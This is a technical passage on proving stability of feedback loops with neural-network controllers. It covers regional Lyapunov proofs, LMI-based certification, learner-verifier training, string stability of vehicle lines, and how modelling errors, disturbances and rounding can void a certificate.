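For the plant $x^+ = 1.2\,x + u$ with the controller $u = -\tanh(x)$, no stability proof can cover every starting state. The control's magnitude never exceeds 1, so when $|x| > 5$ the state grows by more at each step than the controller can remove. Each step multiplies the state by $1.2 - \tanh(x)/x$. When $|x| \le 4$, $\tanh(x)/x$ is at least about 0.25, so this factor is between 0.2 and about 0.95 and the state shrinks. When $|x| \le 1$, the factor is at most 0.44, so a proof restricted to this smaller region can certify faster convergence.

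A regional proof must also show that runs stay in the region. Here they do, since the state's magnitude only decreases. With several state variables, a run can leave a box even while $x^\top Px$ decreases, so the engineer has to use a region of the form $x^\top P x \le c$ that fits inside the box.

### Accepting only certified controllers

Since a joint search for weights and certificate is not convex, *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* separates the two tasks:

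1. Train the controller in simulation, and after every update project the rows of $W$ so that $\eta$ stays unique.
2. Fix the controller and solve the LMI.
3. If the LMI has no solution, train again with a penalty on the violation, change the architecture, or start from a certified linear controller.
4. Accept the controller only if the LMI has a solution or a separate regional proof succeeds.

The penalty in the third step is $\gamma\max\{0, \nu\}$, where $\nu$ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that the LMI requires to be negative semidefinite. Training recomputes $P$ and the $\lambda_i$ periodically and holds them fixed in between. The penalty uses the version of the LMI that also bounds the cost. With the plain stability version, dividing $P$ and all $\lambda_i$ by 100 would make the penalty 100 times smaller without bringing the controller closer to stability, so the engineer would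 also have to fix the size of $P$.

The procedure may never find a controller that passes. The paper reports no experiment with the penalty or with retraining, so it is unclear how often the procedure succeeds. In contrast, the alternating semidefinite projection of Junnarkar and colleagues keeps the controller certified throughout training.

### A virtual sensor in a boiler loop

A network that only estimates a measurement can also destabilise a loop, because the controller acts on its estimates. Hilgert and Schwung analyse a loop with a linearised three-state boiler model, three controllers with limited outputs, and a recurrent network with three hidden units that replaces one measured output with an estimate. They write the loop as one linear system connected to nine fixed nonlinear functions, six from the network and three from the output limits, and apply their linear matrix inequality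 (LMI) to the whole system.

The virtual sensor uses a redesigned gated cell, which mixes the old state and the candidate in proportions that are learned during training and then fixed, rather than varied by a gate. In simulation, the boiler behaved much the same with the virtual sensor as with the real measurement.

The solver succeeded only to within its numerical tolerance of $10^{-5}$. One state of the boiler model is an integrator, which keeps its value forever when the inputs are zero. The stability theorem covers every curve within the stated limits, including those that keep the controller outputs at zero. With those outputs the boiler would never return to its resting point, so the strict inequality can't have an exact solution. The example shows how to set up the analysis but does not prove that this loop is stable. A regional proof, in which the controllers always respond to some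 degree, might succeed.

### When the Lyapunov function is a network

Quadratic functions are often too simple for strongly nonlinear machines. An engineer can instead train a second network $V$ to be positive away from the resting point and to fall at every step of the loop. *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019) trained a controller and a Lyapunov function together by alternating between a learner and a verifier:

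1. The learner trains $V$ on sampled states, with a loss such as $\max\{V(x^+) - V(x) + \epsilon,\ 0\}$ with a small $\epsilon > 0$, which penalises every sample where $V$ does not fall by at least $\epsilon$.
2. The verifier searches the whole region for a state that violates the conditions.
3. If it finds one, the learner adds this state to the samples and trains again.
4. If the verifier proves that there is none, $V$ is a certificate for the region.

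The second step is essential because zero loss on the samples does not guarantee anything about the states between them. For example, suppose a loop follows $x^+ = 0.9\,x$, except that the controller adds a spike between 0.50 and 0.51 that peaks at 0.06 when $x = 0.505$. Three ReLU units can produce this spike. On a grid with spacing 0.01, $V(x) = x^2$ decreases at every nonzero point. But the loop has a fixed point at about 0.5042, where the spike adds exactly the 10% that the state would otherwise lose, so a run that starts there stays there.

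Shen (2025), in *Learning Stability Certificate for Robotics in Real-World Environments*, leaves out the verifier and fits a Lyapunov function $V$ only to recorded tracking errors, so the result cannot rule out such a spike. The condition on $V$ is also too weak, because requiring only $\dot V \le \varepsilon$ for some positive $\varepsilon$ allows $V$ to grow forever.

Checking $V$ on a grid can give a proof if we know how fast the change in $V$ can vary between grid points. But grids quickly become too large as the dimension grows. A spacing of 0.01 on a unit range takes 100 points in one dimension and $10^{12}$ in six. At a million points per second, checking the six-dimensional grid once would take more than 11 days.

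Most verifiers compute bounds on $V(x^+)$ and $V(x)$ over a whole box instead of checking single points, and split the box if the bounds are too loose to show that $V$ falls. For $x^+ = 0.9\,x$ and $V = x^2$ on the interval from 0.5 to 0.6, $V(x^+)$ is at most 0.2916 and $V(x)$ is at least 0.25. These bounds are inconclusive, although $V$ falls at every point in the interval. After splitting at 0.55, $V(x^+)$ is at most 0.2451 and $V(x)$ at least 0.25 in the left half, and $V(x^+)$ is at most 0.2916 and $V(x)$ at least 0.3025 in the right half, which proves that $V$ falls in both.

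Repeated splitting does not help in a box that contains the resting point, because $V(x)$ has a lower bound of zero there. The verifier usually has to leave out a small neighbourhood of this point, which needs a separate argument, such as an LMI for the linearised loop.

Later work used better tools to apply the learner-and-verifier method to larger problems. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Dai and colleagues designed network controllers with verifiable Lyapunov functions in 2021, and that Yang and colleagues extended this in 2024 to controllers that receive only some of the plant's states. Zhou and colleagues consider groups of interconnected machines.

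### Disturbances that grow along a line of vehicles

A line of vehicles can be stable and still dangerous. Suppose each vehicle's error follows

$$x_i^+ = 0.7\,x_i + 0.4\,x_{i-1}$$

where $x_{i-1}$ is the error of the vehicle ahead. Every vehicle is stable on its own, and so is a line of any length, just like a stack of stable layers. But a constant error of 1 in the leading vehicle leads to an error of $0.4/0.3 = 1.33$ in the next one and about 18 in the tenth follower. With 0.2 in place of 0.4, the error shrinks by a third from one vehicle to the next.

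String stability means that disturbances do not grow as they pass along the line. Zhou and colleagues use a version in which one bound on the errors holds for any number of vehicles. Each vehicle gets its own Lyapunov function $V_i$, which must satisfy

$$V_i(x_i^+) \le \sum_j \gamma_{ij} V_j(x_j) + \psi\,\|d_i\|, \qquad \sum_j \gamma_{ij} \le 1-\varepsilon$$

where $j$ runs over the vehicle itself and those it responds to, and $d_i$ is an outside disturbance. With $\gamma$ values of 0.7 and 0.2, the largest $V_i$ in the line shrinks by at least a tenth per step when there is no disturbance. In the long run it is at most $10\psi$ times the largest disturbance, whether the line has five vehicles or five hundred.

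The training program adjusts the $V_i$, the $\gamma_{ij}$ and the controllers together. Each time the verifier finds a violation, the program adds 20 slightly altered copies of it to the training data. Vehicles with identical dynamics and neighbours can share one function, so the verifier checks only one vehicle of each kind.

For a simulated line of 50 vehicles, some with human drivers, verification took about 47 seconds and the whole procedure took about 1,100 seconds. Without sharing, it did not finish within four hours. Verification took about 13 minutes for 20 drones and 10 minutes for 50 power inverters. Each check involves only one machine and its neighbours, so going from 10 to 50 vehicles added only about six seconds. For the same reason, these times are weak evidence about high-dimensional verification.

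The training also changed how the vehicles behaved. Under a slow speed disturbance of 7 m/s, the original controller amplified speed errors between neighbouring vehicles by a factor of up to 4.6. With the certified controller, the largest factor was 0.993.

### Training on bounds instead of samples

*Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) puts the verifier's calculation into the training loss. The method divides the region into cells, bounds each condition over every cell, and minimises the sum of the worst-case violations. When this loss reaches zero, the trained function is already proved to satisfy every condition at every point in the region. During training, the program splits the cells with the largest violations and merges neighbouring cells that pass easily.

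Their method addresses systems with random disturbances and certifies that they reach a goal safely, not that they are stable. The function $V$ must be nonnegative, at most 1 at every allowed start and at least $\beta$ in every unsafe state, and its expected value must fall until the system reaches either the goal or an unsafe state. A nonnegative quantity that starts at 1 and falls on average has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. With $\beta = 20$, the system therefore has at least a 95% chance of reaching the goal without entering an unsafe state. The certificate does not cover what happens afterwards, and the system may leave the goal again. $V$ does not have to fall inside the goal, which avoids the problem near the resting point.

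The cost rises steeply with the number of states, even in a simple test system whose average motion is linear.

| States | Cells | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 607 | 14 seconds |
| 3 | 7,319 | 11 minutes |
| 4 | 61,228 | 71 minutes |
| 5 | 342,208 | 32 hours |

An earlier method that trained on samples and verified afterwards ran out of memory when the system had three states. Kong and colleagues also trained a controller and its certificate together for a tilt-rotor aircraft with three states, and the training took 23 hours.

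For systems with ten state variables, they offer only a statistical guarantee. They check the conditions at a million random states and adjust the last layer of $V$ until all of them pass, which takes about 94 seconds. If the samples are uniform, the conditions then hold, with near certainty, on all but at most 0.013% of the region. In ten dimensions, a cube with 0.013% of the region's volume has sides 41% as long as the region's, so runs could easily pass through a gap of that size.

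### What voids a certificate in use

A certificate for a feedback loop depends on more assumptions than one for a network alone, because it also relies on a model of the machine being controlled. The most common problem is that this model is wrong. Suppose an engineer certifies the loop $x^+ = 0.9\,x + u$ with $u = -1.5\,x$, which multiplies the state by −0.6 at each step. If the real actuator responds 30% more strongly than modeled, the factor is −1.05 and the loop is unstable. A one-step delay in the control also makes the loop unstable on its own. The gentler controller $u = -0.2\,x$ would tolerate both errors, but it settles more slowly.

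The remedy is to prove stability for a range of machines instead of one. A disk margin covers variation in the strength and timing of the control signal. Zhou and colleagues treat uncertain parameters that enter the next state linearly. If $V$ is convex, it is enough to check the extreme combinations of parameter values, because every other machine in the range produces a weighted average of their next states. For example, let $x^+ = a\,x + b\,u$ with $a$ between 0.85 and 0.95, $b$ between 0.8 and 1.2, and $u = -x$. In the four extreme combinations, each step multiplies $x$ by a factor between −0.35 and 0.15, so all machines in the range are stable. Ten uncertain parameters would need 1,024 combinations.

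When only a learned model of the machine is available, Zhou and colleagues require $V$ to fall by an extra margin that covers the model's error. They measure this error on a grid and add an allowance for the gaps between grid points. With three coordinates, a spacing of 0.1 and Lipschitz constants of 1.2 for the machine and 1.3 for the model, the allowance is 0.22, even if the measured error is only 0.01. Reducing the allowance to 0.01 would take about ten million measurements on a unit cube. The method also assumes a known Lipschitz constant for the real machine. $V$ cannot fall by the extra margin at the resting point, where it is already zero, so the proof must leave out a neighbourhood of that point and can show only that the state ends up close to it.

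For the controllers in *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers*, margins against disturbances and modelling errors are still an open problem.

A certificate also stops applying when the loop leaves the range that the proof covers. In the plant $x^+ = 1.2\,x - \tanh(x)$, a single disturbance that pushes the state past 5 is enough to make it grow without limit. Limiting the sensor readings would not help, because the physical state would still be out of range. The engineer can include disturbances in the proof. From any state within $|x| \le 4$, the next state without a disturbance is at most 3.81 in size, so disturbances of up to 0.19 per step cannot push the state out of this region. Larger disturbances require a fallback that acts before the state reaches 5.

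Rounding usually weakens the guarantee without destroying it. If the actuator in this loop accepts only multiples of 0.1, rounding changes the control by up to 0.05. If the state starts within $|x| \le 1$, each step still shrinks it to at most 44% of its previous size and adds an error of at most 0.05, so the state ends up within 0.09 of zero. It will rarely settle at exactly zero, because the control rounds to zero near the resting point and the plant then drifts away. Storing the network's weights with fewer digits also requires rechecking the guarantee.

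The certificate's own numbers also need checking. In the leaky-ReLU example, the published values of $P$ and $\lambda$ are rounded to four decimal places, but recalculating with them still gave a largest eigenvalue of $-2.23 \times 10^{-5}$. Its magnitude is small but far larger than the rounding errors of 64-bit arithmetic. The same check would be a sensible last step for any certificate from a solver with a loose tolerance.

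Retraining requires a new check, but some of the old proof may still be usable. When Zhou and colleagues added five vehicles to a certified line of five, reusing the old controllers and certificates cut verification time from 236 to 61 seconds. Total time fell only from 1,868 to 1,653 seconds, because training took most of it. This reuse is valid only if the original vehicles do not respond to the new ones, as in a line where each vehicle follows the one ahead.

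Online adaptation is harder, because a verifier that takes 47 seconds is too slow for a controller that changes several times per second. All versions of the controller also need the same Lyapunov function, because switching between stable loops can cause instability. With an LMI, this means keeping $P$ fixed and rejecting every update that doesn't satisfy the LMI with that $P$. With a trained convex $V$, the engineer could verify a range of controllers in advance. The next state of a linear plant depends linearly on the network's output weights, so the corner-case argument also applies to these weights. Adaptation could then change them freely within the verified range, but each additional weight doubles the number of corner cases.
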